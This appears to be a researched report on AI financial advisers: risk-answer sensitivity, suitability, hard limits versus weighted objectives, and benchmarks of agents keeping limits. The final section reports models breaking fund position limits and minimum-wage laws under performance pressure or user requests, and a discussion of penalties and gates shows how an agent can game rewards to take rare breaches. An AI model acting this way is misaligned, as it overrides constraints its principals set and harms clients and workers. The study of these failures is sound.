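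On this basis, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. This ratio is lower if the question is more reliable than the panel data suggest. It falls to between 1.4 and 1.8 at a reliability of 0.68, the average for self-reported measures in the Basel–Berlin study.

The comparison assumes that a model told "this answer is very reliable" responds as it would to a perfectly measured attitude. The model might instead ignore the line, or treat it as an instruction to give the answer more weight. The figures also measure each model against its own rule for turning attitude into a portfolio, which could be a bad rule. The 10 to 16 points were measured directly and don't depend on how the model interprets the line or whether its rule is good.

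### A warning compared with a question

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the answer is noisy. Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that about four in ten people choose a different statement when asked again a couple of years later. This cut the average movement by 4.0 to 8.7 points in six models, but by only 1.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol.

The warning had a serious side effect. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, it raised the average recommended holding in shares from 4% to 22%. Clients at the two highest risk levels were advised to hold 6 to 8 percentage points less in shares.

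The formula would also have moved cautious clients somewhat, but towards the allocation that their own age, income and wealth predicted, whereas the models moved everyone towards a generic middle allocation. This is a practical reason to make any adjustment in a separate step, as the researchers advise, rather than in the prompt.

In a smaller test with the Basel–Berlin participants, the researchers gave the models three more of each person's answers, about how likely they were to buy particular investments. The advice for each person varied less, but it also became more cautious and differed less between people. Relative to the differences between people, the advice was not detectably steadier in six of the seven models.

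The most successful remedy was to ask the client. In this test, which used 200 of the households, the models saw the client's previous answer as well as the new one, which was one level away. In one version, the client then explained that they had misunderstood the statements and that the previous answer still held, so a good adviser should ignore the new answer. In another, the client said that the change was deliberate, so a good adviser should follow the new answer.

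| What the model received | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new answer alone | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The new answer and a warning about noise | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| The new answer, a clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The two clients look identical until someone asks, so no model could treat them differently before then. The warning roughly halved both the wanted and the unwanted movement, which helped the client who had made a mistake but hurt the one who had changed their mind. The question kept all of the wanted movement and nearly eliminated the unwanted movement, leaving between 1.1 and 2.9 points in all seven models.

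The researchers wrote their analysis plan before collecting these answers, which makes it less likely that they chose a favorable measure afterwards. But the test was a best case. The researchers supplied the question, so the test doesn't show that a model would ask it unprompted. They also scripted the replies, which stated clearly whether the client's preference had changed. The question offered a third explanation, "uncertainty", which real clients would often give but no scripted client did.

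The question also relied on a previous answer, which a new client would not have. The adviser would then have to notice that the client's answer conflicts with the facts, as with the 62-year-old's tick, and this has not yet been tested.

### What happens when real people reply

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a language-model adviser. They recruited 64 people at a university and got usable data from 60. Each participant read a short story about an investor, such as someone who wanted steady income from established companies, and played that investor in conversation. The adviser asked questions and wrote a profile of the investor. The participant then discussed four companies with the adviser, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each.

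The researchers knew which three preferences each story contained, so they could check the profiles. The model identified 70% of the preferences correctly on average, and a human expert with the same instructions identified 85%. The model did nearly as well as the expert on two of the three investors. On the third, who wanted undervalued companies and accepted short-term losses, the model scored about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The expert scored 89% on that investor, but this figure comes from only three conversations.

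Some errors came from participants who confused "growth" shares with "value" shares or contradicted themselves. Others came from the model, which sometimes recorded preferences the participant had not expressed, especially after an unsure or contradictory reply, a kind the scripted clients never gave.

A mostly wrong profile seemed to be worse than none. The researchers compared each participant's ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when they are reversed. The correlation averaged 0.48 when the adviser had a mostly accurate profile, 0.11 when it had none, and −0.23 when the profile was mostly wrong.

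That last figure probably exaggerates the harm done by the profile. A participant who misunderstood the story, or didn't know what a value share was, could have given the adviser wrong answers and then ranked the shares badly for the same reason. Giving some participants a wrong profile at random would have separated the effect of the profile from the effect of the participant's own confusion.

Participants were poor judges of the advice. They rated how well the adviser understood their needs at 5.7 out of 7 when it used the profile and 5.8 when it did not. In a second comparison, participants ranked shares less well with a cheerful, outgoing adviser than with a more careful one, but were more willing to use the cheerful one. With about 30 people ranking four shares each, the difference in ranking quality could be chance. The mistaken confidence is more worrying, because approving each trade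 protects clients only if they can recognize bad advice.

The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now well out of date. Current models would probably keep better track of a contradictory conversation. A better model might also be better at noticing when clients are unsure of what they want, but it would not make them more certain.

### Comparisons with human advisers

In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and ordinary people how much fictional investors should put in risky assets. Both groups considered the investors' characteristics broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but the advisers' own characteristics and portfolios also affected their advice.

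*From Humans to Algorithms*, a 2026 paper by the same four researchers, added a language model. According to Bakshi and colleagues, the model's advice responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as the human advice did. Choukhmane and colleagues add that the model's advice varied substantially at random.

The humans may have responded too little, so a response three times as strong as theirs is not necessarily excessive by the same factor. In the Canadian data described earlier, the average gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients was about 40 points, not far below the 48 to 72 points in the seven-model test. This comparison is rough because the scales differ.

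Another comparison seems to suggest the opposite. Baeckström and Matkovskyy had 190 professional advisers and nine language models choose from seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients, all wealthy. Most of the AI set-ups recommended more cautious portfolios than the humans and responded less to differences between clients, according to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026). Some newer models recommended more risk than the humans, and one GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the overall distribution of the humans' recommendations.

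The two findings are compatible because a model can respond strongly to one fact and weakly to the others. If two clients give the same answer about risk but differ in their debts, dependents and plans, a human adviser may treat them differently while a model gives them nearly the same portfolio. The studies also used different models and clients, which may explain some of the contrast.

Cautious advice can also reduce returns. In the study's projections, £100,000 grew over 20 years to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI set-up. A 1% annual fee for the human adviser reduced the first figure to about £190,300, removing almost all of the difference. These estimates depend on assumed returns, and the gap could be very different in real markets.

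### Advice on prompts that ordinary people wrote

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote a neat client profile. Choukhmane and colleagues instead used prompts from members of the public, and their results are more favorable to the models.

The researchers kept the prompts of 952 survey respondents. The respondents described their finances in 43 words on average, and only 34% of the descriptions included a dollar amount. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 onwards. Every year, each simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a prompt written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the details updated, and followed the advice exactly.

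The model often raised topics that people had not mentioned. Only 6% of respondents mentioned having cash available, but 84% of the advice did, usually because the model recommended an emergency fund. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. Almost everybody in the simulation came to own shares, compared with two-thirds of the respondents.

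In one published example, GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund of three to six months of essential expenses. That is a good default, but it doesn't make up for not knowing about the bill. If the 62-year-old spends $4,000 a month on essentials, a six-month fund would hold $24,000, which is $36,000 less than the $60,000 bill.

A model may also assume a long time horizon when it isn't given one. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three older models answer Charles Schwab's risk questionnaire 100 times each in the role of "an individual investor". The models chose an investment period of five years or less in only seven of 300 runs. The models weren't advising a client, so the result is only a hint about what they would assume for one.

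Some of GPT-5.2's advice was poor. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, it told them to cut spending by a similar percentage, even if they had plenty of savings. It mostly advised people on where to put new money and rarely told them to rebalance what they already held, so their portfolios drifted with the market. Over 98% of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were 4% of savings or less. A standard economic model would produce this much saving only if people valued next year's spending about 3% more than this year's, but economists normally assume they value it less.

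The advice also depended on who was asking. Prompts from men led to advice that produced about 5% more wealth at age 60 than prompts from women, and the gap between people with high and low financial literacy was similar. To study the gender gap, the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's sex. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from what men and women wrote, and the other third came from the label. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, found a similar effect in 33 models. Changing only the word "man" to "woman" reduced the recommended holding of share funds by 1.8 percentage points. The gap shrank but did not vanish when the prompt included more information about the investor.

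Choukhmane and colleagues got similar main results from GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model, and from Gemini 3 Flash. Their simulation measures what would happen if people followed the advice every year for life, which few would do.

### How all of these results can be true

Most of these findings could come from one simple adviser, such as the one that recommends 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in shares and adds 15 points for clients under 50. On average it recommends 57.5% in shares, with more for younger clients than for older ones. An economist would call its advice an improvement on the portfolios of households that own few or no shares, much as Choukhmane and colleagues do.

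In an audit like Ross and Lo's, risk tolerance would have 90% of the weight. In a same-person audit, the advice would move by 20 points whenever a client ticked the neighboring box. The adviser would also respond strongly to declared risk tolerance while ignoring income, debts and upcoming bills, as the two comparisons with humans suggest. If a confused client ticked the wrong box, the adviser would recommend the portfolio that matched that box.

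The researchers therefore disagree more about how to judge the models' behavior than about what the models do. Recommendations that are sensible on average are better than what many people do without advice. But suitability concerns the individual client, and a sensible average could hide a bad recommendation for someone with an unusual need.

### Why these experiments don't measure unsuitability or losses

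Suitability depends on whether a particular recommendation fits a particular client, and a crude rule can give many clients advice that fits. Ross and Lo therefore go too far when they argue that a recommendation based on a single dominant fact is unsuitable by the legal standard. Their evidence is more relevant to how a firm reaches its advice. FINRA expects brokers to analyze all the relevant facts in a client's profile, and a broker whose model barely responds to income or debts might struggle to show that it did. A company that only runs a general-purpose chatbot may owe no suitability duty.

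A large change in the advice doesn't show whether the advice is suitable either. In the good client file described earlier, the 62-year-old could hold at most 42% of the $340,000 in shares without risking too large a loss. In a same-person audit, a move from 10% to 35% in shares and a move from 30% to 55% both count as 25-point changes, but only the second exceeds that limit.

Nobody in these experiments lost money on the advice. Bakshi and colleagues recorded recommendations for households that never received them, and Takayanagi's participants ranked shares for imaginary investors. The wealth figures reported by King and by Choukhmane and colleagues are projections. To measure losses, researchers would have to follow real clients and estimate what they would have done without the advice.

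Some newer tests are closer to a supervisor's file review. *ShiJianBench* (2026) uses a language model to grade investment advice. The model passes or fails the advice on compliance, for example on whether the adviser guaranteed returns or encouraged unsuitable risks, and separately scores its fit to the client from 0 to 2. *BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) sets limits for three types of investor and tests models with prompts designed to bias them. The models' first drafts broke at least one limit in 48% to 86% of test cases. The researchers chose these limits themselves, so a draft that breaks one does not necessarily break the law.

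A firm could run a more direct test with the 62-year-old's profile by stating the $60,000 bill, repeating the request many times with each of the four risk answers, and recording how much the model recommended keeping in cash. The mix recommended for the other $340,000 could reasonably change with the risk answer, but the $60,000 should stay in cash every time. The test would cost little, since Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for the 47,264 requests in their main audit and its checks.

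## Hard limits and weighted objectives compared formally

An adviser that kept the $60,000 in cash whichever box the client ticked would be treating the bill as a hard constraint. For the other $340,000, the adviser could cap the percentage in shares, or deduct points for risk and pick the portfolio with the highest score. These two methods can produce the same portfolio under one set of forecasts but very different portfolios when the forecasts change.

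### The standard portfolio problem

Harry Markowitz formalized the trade-off between risk and return in 1952. In the simplest version, the client holds only shares and cash, and the adviser chooses the share allocation that maximizes this score:

score = w × m − (g / 2) × w² × s²

- w is the fraction of the money in shares.
- m is the expected yearly return on shares, minus the return on cash.
- s is the volatility of shares, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly return.
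- g is the client's risk aversion. A higher g means a larger deduction for the same risk.

The first part of the score is the expected gain from holding shares, and the second is the deduction for risk. Doubling the share allocation doubles the expected gain but quadruples the deduction, so beyond some point more shares lower the score. That point comes when m = g × w × s², which gives:

w = m / (g × s²)

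Suppose m is 5% and s is 18%. For a client with a g of 3.86, the best share allocation is 0.05 / (3.86 × 0.0324), or 40%. An adviser that ignored g and maximized expected return under a 40% cap would also choose 40%. That cap is slightly below the 42% limit calculated earlier for the 62-year-old, who could not afford to lose more than $50,000.

| Forecast return above cash | Weighted objective only | 40% cap only | Both |
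| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 24% | 40% | 24% |
| 5% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 8% | 64% | 40% | 40% |

At a forecast of 8%, the weighted objective puts $217,600 in shares, although nothing about the client has changed. If shares then fell by 35%, the client would lose about $76,000. With the cap they would lose $47,600, which they can afford. But the cap alone is worse when the forecast drops to 3%, because it leaves the client with 40% in shares.

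Return forecasts of 5% and 8% are hard to tell apart because, with volatility of 18%, even 50 years of data leave a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points in the average return. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) notes that small changes in the forecasts produce large changes in a Markowitz portfolio. It uses a hard limit on risk instead of a deduction for risk because the limit is easier to interpret. *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (2024), which extends the method for practical use, also recommends a risk limit because portfolio managers often have a target in mind, such as 8% volatility.

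### What the cap costs

The cap is expensive for a client who minds risk less than the adviser assumed. If the client's true g is 2, the best share allocation at a 5% forecast is 77%. The loss from holding a different allocation is (g / 2) × s² × (difference in w)², which here is 0.0324 × 0.37², or about 0.45 percentage points a year, roughly $1,500 on $340,000.

This loss is in risk-adjusted return, the score above. The client's expected return falls by much more, about 1.9 points, but most of the lost return would only have compensated them for the extra risk.

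A wrong forecast causes a similar loss under the weighted objective. If the client's g really is 3.86 and the adviser expects 8% when the true figure is 5%, the client holds 64% in shares instead of 40% and loses 0.36 points a year. So the cap does better than the weighted objective only if the cap is more reliable than the forecast.

A limit can even raise returns. *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* describes a test on 74 large American companies over about 17 years, with artificial forecasts that got the direction of returns right 52.1% of the time. The basic method returned 3.7% a year and at its worst was down 78.9% from its peak. Limits on the size of each holding raised the return to 20.2% and cut the worst loss to 30.0%. These returns are not achievable in practice, partly because the data included only companies that survived the whole period. The basic method also used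 heavy borrowing and short selling, so bad forecasts could do far more harm than they would in a retail client's fund portfolio.

*Robust Asset Allocation for Robo-Advisors* (2019) is more skeptical of limits on holdings. It describes a result that they give the same portfolio as a problem without limits but with altered inputs. For the client with a g of 2, the 40% cap has the same effect as cutting the forecast from 5% to 2.6%. According to the paper, such limits bring in the portfolio designer's personal views. This criticism is fair for a cap that a designer added to improve returns, but less convincing for one that follows from the client's own statement about how much they can lose.

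### When a weight can replace a limit

The match at a 5% forecast is an example of a general result. Suppose the adviser maximizes expected return but must keep volatility at or below 7.2%, the volatility of a portfolio with 40% in shares. Loosening the limit slightly would allow more return, and the extra return per unit of extra risk is the limit's Lagrange multiplier. If the adviser drops the limit and instead maximizes expected return minus the multiplier times risk, it chooses the same portfolio.

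When risk is measured as half the variance, as in the score above, the multiplier is 3.86, equal to g. *Linear and Nonlinear Partial Integro-Differential Equations arising from Finance* (2022) therefore treats the multiplier as a measure of the investor's risk aversion.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a version of this result for convex problems. Roughly, these are problems in which a blend of two permitted choices is also permitted and scores at least as well as the average of the two. But the multiplier is correct only for the estimates used to calculate it. At an 8% forecast, the multiplier for the same volatility limit is 6.17, and an adviser that kept using 3.86 would exceed the limit. Finding the new multiplier requires solving the problem with the limit included, which already gives the answer the multiplier was meant to produce.

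If a problem is not convex, there may be no weight that gives the right solution. One of Ramirez and colleagues' examples minimizes cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below some level between 0 and 1, with x between 0 and 90 degrees. The solution is the angle at which sin(x) just reaches the limit. If a developer instead minimizes cos(x) + c × sin(x), no value of c gives that angle. Any c below 1 gives 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives 0 degrees, which meets the limit but makes cos(x) as large as possible.

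An agent that makes a series of decisions can face a similar problem. Suppose strategy A earns 10 a day at a risk of 2, strategy B earns 4 at no risk, and the agent's average risk must not exceed 1. The best plan is to use each strategy half the time. If the developer replaces the limit with a penalty subtracted from earnings for each unit of risk, the agent will choose A every day when the penalty is below 3 and B every day when it is above 3. At exactly 3 the two strategies tie, so an even split scores no better than any other mix.

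*ReLOAD* (2023), a reinforcement learning paper, calls the belief that the right fixed weights will solve such problems the "scalarization fallacy". Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues give another example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the best strategy. They solve this by letting the agent see the current weights on the constraints and updating those weights while it acts.

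Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed weights because they make requirements easy to relax unnoticed. An examiner can check "no more than 40% in shares" against an account. A g of 3.86 means little without the forecast, and lowering it to 3 could pass for a technical adjustment even though it raises the share allocation to 51%. They prefer training methods that state the limit and increase the penalty whenever the model breaks it. They accept fixed weights for genuine preferences, and acknowledge that a model can satisfy a limit on its training data and still break it on new data.

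### Why a large penalty may not prevent a rare breach

A developer might try to make an agent respect a limit by subtracting a very large penalty for each breach. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for controlling AI agents, gives a short counterexample. The agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a risky one. The risky action earns G, except that with probability ε it breaks a hard constraint and incurs a penalty of M. Its expected score is:

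(1 − ε) × G − ε × M

This is positive whenever ε is less than G / (G + M). So however large the penalty, the agent will take the risky action if a breach is rare enough.

Suppose the agent can lend out the 62-year-old's $60,000 for a few weeks and earn $300, with one chance in 10,000 that the money comes back too late to pay the bill. With a penalty of $1 million for missing the bill, the expected penalty is only $100, so the agent lends the money. If it did this for a million clients, about 100 would be unable to pay. A penalty of just over $3 million would stop it, but not if the chance of a late return were one in 100,000.

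Besanson doesn't claim that a reward can never represent a constraint. A developer who knew the largest possible gain and the smallest possible chance of a breach could calculate a large enough penalty. But developers don't know these bounds for an agent that finds its own trades. Besanson adds that extremely large penalties make the reward numerically harder to work with.

One could object that people sensibly accept tiny risks every day. No rule could remove all risk of missing the bill anyway, since even a bank can fail, so the hard constraint has to cover an action, such as moving any of the $60,000 out of cash. A gate, which is a check outside the model that blocks forbidden actions, can detect that action before it happens. A limit on a forecast is weaker. In the test of Markowitz portfolios, the basic method strictly limited forecast volatility to 10%, but actual volatility was 14.5%.

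Some developers use the word "gate" for a penalty. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026), Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues trained a model to advise businesses, using another language model to score its advice from 0 to 1. Their "safety gate" sets the score to 0 if the judge considers the advice seriously harmful. This discourages harmful advice during training but doesn't block it afterwards. If bold advice scored 0.95 when judged safe and cautious advice always scored 0.85, bold advice would earn a higher average score as long as the judge rejected it less than about 10% of the time. An unreadable answer scores −0.5, which is lower than the score for a harmful one.

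### Limits on the average and limits on every account

Even a method with an explicit limit may apply it only on average. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains language models to be helpful without being harmful, began with a limit on the harm in every response. That was difficult to guarantee for all possible responses, so the researchers limited the average harm instead.

An average can hide serious failures. Suppose 1,000 clients each need $60,000 in cash, and an adviser leaves 900 of them with $65,000 and 100 with $15,000. The average is $60,000, yet 100 clients cannot pay their bills. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation", because very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Its method penalizes unsafe responses without letting safe ones offset them, which reduced the number of unsafe responses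 from models that already met the average limit.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski et al., 2026) describes the same problem for agents with spending budgets. If training pools all the budgets, an agent can exceed the small ones and compensate on the large ones. An adviser that did this would fail the clients with the least room for error. Two of the training methods tested in the paper therefore track overspending separately for each budget size. This is stricter than a pooled average, but it still limits only the rate of overspending across many tasks, so an individual task can exceed its budget.

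Statistical guarantees can also leave individual clients unprotected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on *Safe RLHF* and aims for high confidence that the trained model meets its limit. But if the limit is on average harm, even near certainty that the model meets it does not protect the 100 clients with $15,000. The suitability duty applies to each client, so a gate for the cash rule has to check each account.

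### The case against hard limits

A hard constraint on the $60,000 is better justified by the unreliability of the agent's estimates than by the client's preferences. Taken literally, the constraint means that the client would turn down a million dollars rather than be one dollar short for a day, which hardly anyone would do. But an agent that compares thousands of trades will tend to select those whose gains it has overestimated most, so a gain that seems large enough to justify a breach may well be an error.

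Hard limits can also turn small errors into large changes. Suppose a firm caps shares at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on which of four risk answers the client gives. If the 62-year-old moved by one answer, as people often do when asked again, the cap would change by $68,000.

The four bands cause this jump, and a weighted objective with one value of g per answer would jump too. A cap based on affordable losses changes smoothly. If the client isn't sure whether they could afford to lose $45,000 or $55,000, the same calculation puts the cap on shares between 38% and 46%. The adviser could trade freely below 38%, ask the client before going above it, and have the gate block anything over 46%.

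Market movements can also push a portfolio past a hard limit. If shares rise by 10% and other holdings stay flat, a 40% allocation to shares becomes 42.3%, and a strict cap on holdings would force a sale. *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* warns that correcting every slight breach can lead to excessive trading. One solution is to apply the 40% cap only to purchases and set a higher level at which the adviser must sell.

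More seriously, limits can conflict. Suppose the client says "keep $60,000 in cash" and "never sell shares at a loss". The shares fall below their purchase price, an unexpected expense reduces the cash to $40,000, and the client has no other assets to sell. The adviser can restore the cash only by selling shares at a loss, so it cannot follow both instructions. In portfolio optimization, such conflicts are most common during market stress, when a manager is already under pressure.

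A priority order settles many of these conflicts. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave trading agents two ranked levels of hard constraints, with preferences below both. The agents had to state which rules they had checked and how any conflict affected their decision. For the 62-year-old, the cash rule should rank above the rule against selling at a loss, because missing the bill would do more harm. The adviser could find this conflict in advance by testing the client's rules against a 35% fall in shares, then ask the client which rule should take priority.

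When no permitted action remains, the adviser can decline to act, much as EU firms must recommend nothing if nothing is suitable. Besanson's framework blocks an action if a human cannot review it in time. Blocking is a good default for a new purchase but can be a bad one for a sale needed to pay tomorrow's bill. Each limit therefore needs its own default, which might be to do nothing, raise cash or alert a person.

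Limits also become outdated. If the bill turns out to be $20,000, the rule needlessly keeps $40,000 in cash. If the bill is $80,000, it allows trades that leave the client short. Tying the rule to the unpaid amount and giving it a review date would help, but the adviser still has to find out that the bill has changed. Weighted objectives also depend on current facts, but using somewhat outdated ones may shift the portfolio only slightly.

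The strongest objection to a hard limit is that the money belongs to the client. Someone with a g of 2 may understand the risk, want 77% in shares and resent paying $1,500 a year for protection they did not request. Where the law allows it, letting the client override the limit answers most of this objection. The adviser shows the client the possible loss in dollars, and the client confirms the change through a channel that the agent can't operate, so the limit still binds the agent. The change takes effect after a short delay. The record should show who first suggested it, since an agent could talk a client into an override.

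### Mixed designs

Because each method fails in different circumstances, many designs use both. The simplest puts a few hard limits outside the model and lets the model weigh everything else. Besanson favors this because a model can misread or ignore an instruction in its prompt but can't get around a trading tool that refuses the order. The tool still has to contain the right rule. If its developer forgot to count unsettled purchases, it would approve trades that spend the $60,000 and record them as checked.

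A program outside the model can also repair a bad portfolio. Kukreja and colleagues, whose test of biased prompts came up earlier, had a program replace any draft that broke a limit with the nearest permitted portfolio, so all the final portfolios met the limits. The median correction was equivalent to moving about 5% of the money from one fund to another. For conservative investors, the average correction was equivalent to moving 16% to 33%, depending on the model and how the researchers prompted it.

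The researchers favor this design because it keeps most of the model's proposal and records the draft, the breach and the repair. But the nearest permitted portfolio may not be a good one. The 16 funds in the test did not include a cash fund, so the program could not have set aside the $60,000. A large correction is a reason to ask the client more questions before trading.

Another compromise is a soft limit, which penalizes only the amount above the limit. According to *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (2017), a large enough penalty prevents any breach of the limit whenever that is possible. The size needed depends on the forecast. For the client with a g of 2, a penalty of 3 cents a year for each dollar above the cap keeps shares at 40% when the forecast is 5%. When the forecast is 8%, shares rise to 77% under the same penalty.

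*Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* favors soft limits for risk and trading volume, so that an automatic system always has a permitted action, even if it is not to trade. It keeps bans on borrowing and limits from a client's mandate hard. To set the penalties for exceeding the soft limits, it suggests solving the problem on past data with hard limits, recording the Lagrange multipliers, and using, for example, their 80th percentile. Each limit should then hold very roughly 80% of the time. That may be acceptable for a volatility target, but not for a limit that protects money the client needs to pay a bill.

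A probability limit caps the chance of a bad outcome. For example, the client might accept at most a 1% chance of losing more than $50,000 in a year. If share returns follow a bell curve, the largest permitted share allocation is:

w = L / (z × s − m)

L is the affordable loss as a fraction of the portfolio, here 0.147, and z is 2.33 for a 1% chance or 1.64 for a 5% chance. With the original forecast of 5%, the limit on shares is 40% of the portfolio for a 1% chance and 60% for a 5% chance. The two advisers who recommended 30% and 60% to the 62-year-old could therefore express much of their disagreement as a choice of probability, which the client can discuss more easily than a value of g. Raising the forecast to 8% raises the 1% limit only to 43%, whereas it raised the allocation under the weighted objective to 64%.

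Actual share returns include more extreme falls than a bell curve predicts, so these limits are too generous. A 1% limit for a million clients would allow an average of 10,000 large losses a year, but they would be concentrated in crash years, when most of the clients would lose money at once.

Developers can also train an agent to plan within its limits, such as by leaving enough money for the next trade. A gate can only block trades. Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of rewarding agents for finishing tasks within a budget of steps, tool calls or generated text. Giving a fixed score of −1 whenever an agent exceeded its budget generally produced the best compliance. However, agents trained this way had a success rate within budget that was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points when exceeding the budget scored 0. No method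 produced perfect compliance, so an agent handling real money would still need a gate.

### Letting users choose which limits are hard

Clients could decide which limits are hard. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system in which people write constraints in ordinary language and mark each one as hard or soft. An earlier version used a slider for strictness, but people struggled to choose a number or understand its effect. Most clients would probably have the same trouble choosing g.

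The system translates each hard constraint into formal logic and back into English so that the user can confirm the meaning. A program then checks plans against the hard constraints, and a language model rates how well they fit the soft ones. The system ranks plans that break hard constraints lower but still shows them to users.

Twelve people tried four versions while planning a vacation, a wedding or a dinner party. They found the version with both hard and soft constraints more useful and satisfying than the one with only hard constraints. Their ratings of it were not significantly different from their ratings of the version with only soft constraints, but they needed fewer corrections with both. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in the ratings.

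Users forgave missed preferences but not missed hard constraints. For one participant, a single rule that the system kept failing to check was a "deal breaker". Lee and colleagues therefore advise using hard constraints sparingly, where the system can reliably enforce them.

Six professionals who tried the system on their own work relied much more on hard constraints, including deadlines, regulations and budgets, but had trouble remembering them all. An adviser should therefore ask the 62-year-old about upcoming expenses and propose the cash rule itself. The professionals also wanted numerical limits, such as a $3,500 budget, but the system's logic was designed for the order of events and could not fully check them. The $60,000 rule is also a numerical limit, but a brokerage can check it by subtraction.

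## Tests of whether AI agents keep to stated limits

A brokerage can check the $60,000 rule by subtraction, but until someone builds that check, the client depends on the agent to follow a limit in its instructions while pursuing its other goals. Several experiments, mostly in simulated businesses and markets, have tested whether language models do this.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which a model has to act through software tools, for example by placing a trade, setting a wage or recommending a product. For numerical limits, a program compares the number the model entered with the limit, so a model can't pass just by promising to comply. The cases put three kinds of pressure on the model: a performance target alone, a user's request to break the limit, and pressure to break it from another party, such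 as a manager.

### A return target and a position limit

In the position-limit cases, the model manages a fund that may hold only a certain share of its money, such as 20%, in any one asset. When the models had a return target and were not asked to break the limit, GPT-5.4-mini broke it in 92% of scored actions and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in 94%. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke it in 2%. When the user explicitly asked them to break the limit, none of the eight models complied.

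The table shows the average breach rate across the eight models for three of the limits, with the lowest and highest rates in parentheses.

| Limit | Target only | Pressure from another party | User asks for a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a fund in one asset | 38% (2–94%) | 24% (0–81%) | 0% |
| Client's stated risk tolerance | 2% (0–19%) | 16% (0–88%) | 10% (0–81%) |
| Minimum wage | 5% (0–25%) | 18% (0–77%) | 82% (44–100%) |

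Each combination of limit and pressure averages about 16 cases, and each model ran each case three times, so small differences between rates mean little.

Ling and colleagues compare the position-limit result to a company whose performance measure leaves out a legal requirement, where employees who chase the measure may break the rule without being asked. Another possible explanation is that a request to break a limit reminds the model that the limit exists. GPT-5.4-mini's results fit this explanation, since its breach rate fell from 92% to 0% when another party pushed for a breach, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 6% to 42%.

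In the minimum-wage tests, by contrast, every model set an illegal wage in at least 44% of scored actions when the user asked for one. A firm therefore can't assume that a model that refuses one improper request will refuse others.

The cases about risk tolerance are the closest to suitability law. In one, an adviser is 12% behind a target for client assets, and higher-risk products count double towards it, an incentive much like those at some Korean banks. When given only a target of this kind, seven of the eight models never recommended a product above the client's stated risk tolerance. That is encouraging, but the test doesn't cover risk capacity, so an agent could pass it and still put the 62-year-old's $60,000 into shares because the client ticked "above-average risk".

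### Cases in which the model does nothing

These rates count only the runs in which the model acted, which makes a large difference for GLM-5. When the user asked for an illegal wage, GLM-5 took no action in 71% of runs and set an illegal wage in 17%, but its published breach rate is 57%. The figures are consistent with 48 runs, of which 34 ended without action and 8 ended in a breach. The published rate would then be 8 of the 14 runs in which the model acted.

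Ling and colleagues publish this breakdown only for GLM-5, so the 92% and 94% for the position limit are hard to convert into shares of all cases. For example, if GPT-5.4-mini had traded in only half of its runs, it would have broken the limit in 46% of all its runs. The 0% for outright requests is also 0% of all cases.

Scoring only the cases where a model acts prevents it from getting a good score by never doing anything. But doing nothing is sometimes correct for an adviser, so a test of advisers would have to specify when. For example, an agent should decline to buy an unsuitable fund, but it should raise cash for a bill due tomorrow. A supervisor would also want to know how often the agent's trades break a limit and how many clients end up with such a trade.

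### A target that the limit puts out of reach

Ling and colleagues also ran each model for 30 periods with a memory of its earlier actions, and raised its target after every ten periods. In a matched control, the target stayed at its starting level.

During the first ten periods, no model broke the position limit. The target then rose above what any permitted trade could achieve, and the models broke the limit in an average of 87.5% of scored actions, and in 84.0% during the last ten periods. The controls had no breaches, so neither the length of the test nor the basic difficulty of the task explains the change.

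GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had broken the position limit in only 2% of the single decisions, but in the middle period they broke it in 100% and 90% of scored actions, respectively. A firm that tested either model only with achievable targets might have concluded that the model was safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the limit least often, in 20% of scored actions in the middle period and 45% in the last.

A similar test used the legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan a month as the limit. In the last ten periods, meeting the cost target required a wage of 2,200 yuan, and five of the eight models paid less than the minimum. The other three, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never did. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 thus kept to a wage law under pressure, although they had not kept to a limit on a fund.

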